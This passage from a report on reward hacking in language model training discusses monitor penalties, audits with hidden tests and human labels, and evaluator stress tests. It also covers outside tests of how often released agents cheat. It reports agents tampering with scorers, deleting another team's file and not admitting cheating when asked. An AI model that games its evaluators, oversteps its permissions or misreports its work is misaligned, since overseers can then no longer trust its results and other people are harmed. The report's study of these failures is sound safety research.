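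| Task and monitor | Change in hacking, simple penalty | Change in hacking, improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | None | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | None | −86.2 points |

The improved designs reduced medical hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance dropped by 1.2 points with the probe and did not drop with the judge. For biographies, the lower threshold and the better judge accounted for most of the improvement. With the probe, the easier problems and the dropped answers made the results slightly worse.

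Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring does not replace careful task design. In all three tasks they knew the loophole in advance, so they could measure each change's real effect. A developer facing an unknown exploit could apply the same changes but would find it harder to tell whether they had worked.

### Auditing the policy

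An audit needs a standard that played no part in the reward. In Ward and colleagues' number task, a hidden copy of the original test exposed the hacks that the monitor had missed. By contrast, in *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that hidden tests added little to an AI judge for detecting cheating on programming problems, as the judge was already very good at spotting unambiguous cases. But unlike a policy audited by its own evaluator, those agents had not been trained to satisfy the judge.

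When a task has no answer key, developers usually check the evaluator against a periodic sample of human judgments. A small sample can expose a large gap. If a judge accepts 94% of answers and only 20% are right, as in Zhou's experiment, twenty careful labels would reveal the problem. Rare exploits require larger samples. If 1% of answers contain an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Labelling the highest-scoring answers first should find exploits sooner, because optimization selects those answers. The human labels must also record what the developer wants, which the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o trial did not.

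A check that takes fewer resources is to change an answer in ways that should not affect its score. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) turn this into a test for use during training. They alter either the form of an answer or its content, check that each altered version still means what it should, and measure which kind of change affects the score more. If padding raises a summary's score and omitting a main point barely lowers it, the policy's gains probably come from form.

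On 1,200 human-labelled language model outputs, 74.2% of the test's alarms were correct, and it caught 78.6% of gaming cases. Warning signs appeared before quality declined. When the researchers used the test to correct training, the model's win rate with human raters rose by 8.3 percentage points.

The share of correct alarms depends on how common gaming is. If half of the labelled outputs involved gaming, the test must have flagged about 27% of the honest ones. With the same error rates, only about 13% of its alarms would be correct in a run where 5% of outputs involved gaming. The test is therefore better for tracking a trend across many outputs than for deciding whether a single output involved gaming. It also covers only the kinds of change that its designers thought of, and Akter and colleagues found that these must be redesigned for each new domain.

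### How often released models cheat

Outside testers can also audit finished models, though without seeing how the developers trained them. The security company Gray Swan launched one such test, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, as the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) lists most of the rates below.

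| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. The spread in rates suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable in a capable model, but the test can't show which training methods caused the differences. It also covers only 25 scenarios, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

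The UK AI Security Institute had tested five earlier models on cybersecurity tasks in July. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese account of the test. Reading the models' written reasoning also missed some cases. The tasks and definitions differ from Gray Swan's, so the lower rates in December do not measure progress.

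### Which methods add information

Suppose two developers train the summarizer from the same starting model with the same judge, but one wants short summaries for busy readers and the other wants thorough ones for researchers. A method that would give both developers the same policy can't be supplying information about what either of them wants.

A KL penalty and an exploration bonus both fail this test. An ensemble of reward models trained on one set of labels also fails, although it can remove random error. Early stopping fails if the developers stop after a fixed number of updates, but passes if each developer stops when their own readers' ratings peak. The methods that fail can slow drift or keep alternatives available until something else indicates which direction training should take.

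Restricting the update's direction passes the test only because of its clean examples, which would be short for one developer and long for the other. GRAFT and penalties from a monitor add whatever information the monitor has, so the developer must be able to recognize at least one kind of failure. In Dynalize, the information comes from the model that writes the penalties. That model may detect that every summary opens the same way, but it would have to be told that readers wanted shorter ones. A judge that commits to its own answer before grading adds information only on problems that it can solve and the policy can't.

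Answer keys, rule-based checks and human labels give the most direct information about the objective, but only for what they cover. The timing of that information also matters. Baldo and colleagues corrected their reward model using everything they had learned from one run, and the next policy exploited other faults. A developer with a fixed labelling budget therefore has reason to save part of it for late in training, when the policy produces answers that nobody could have labelled at the start.
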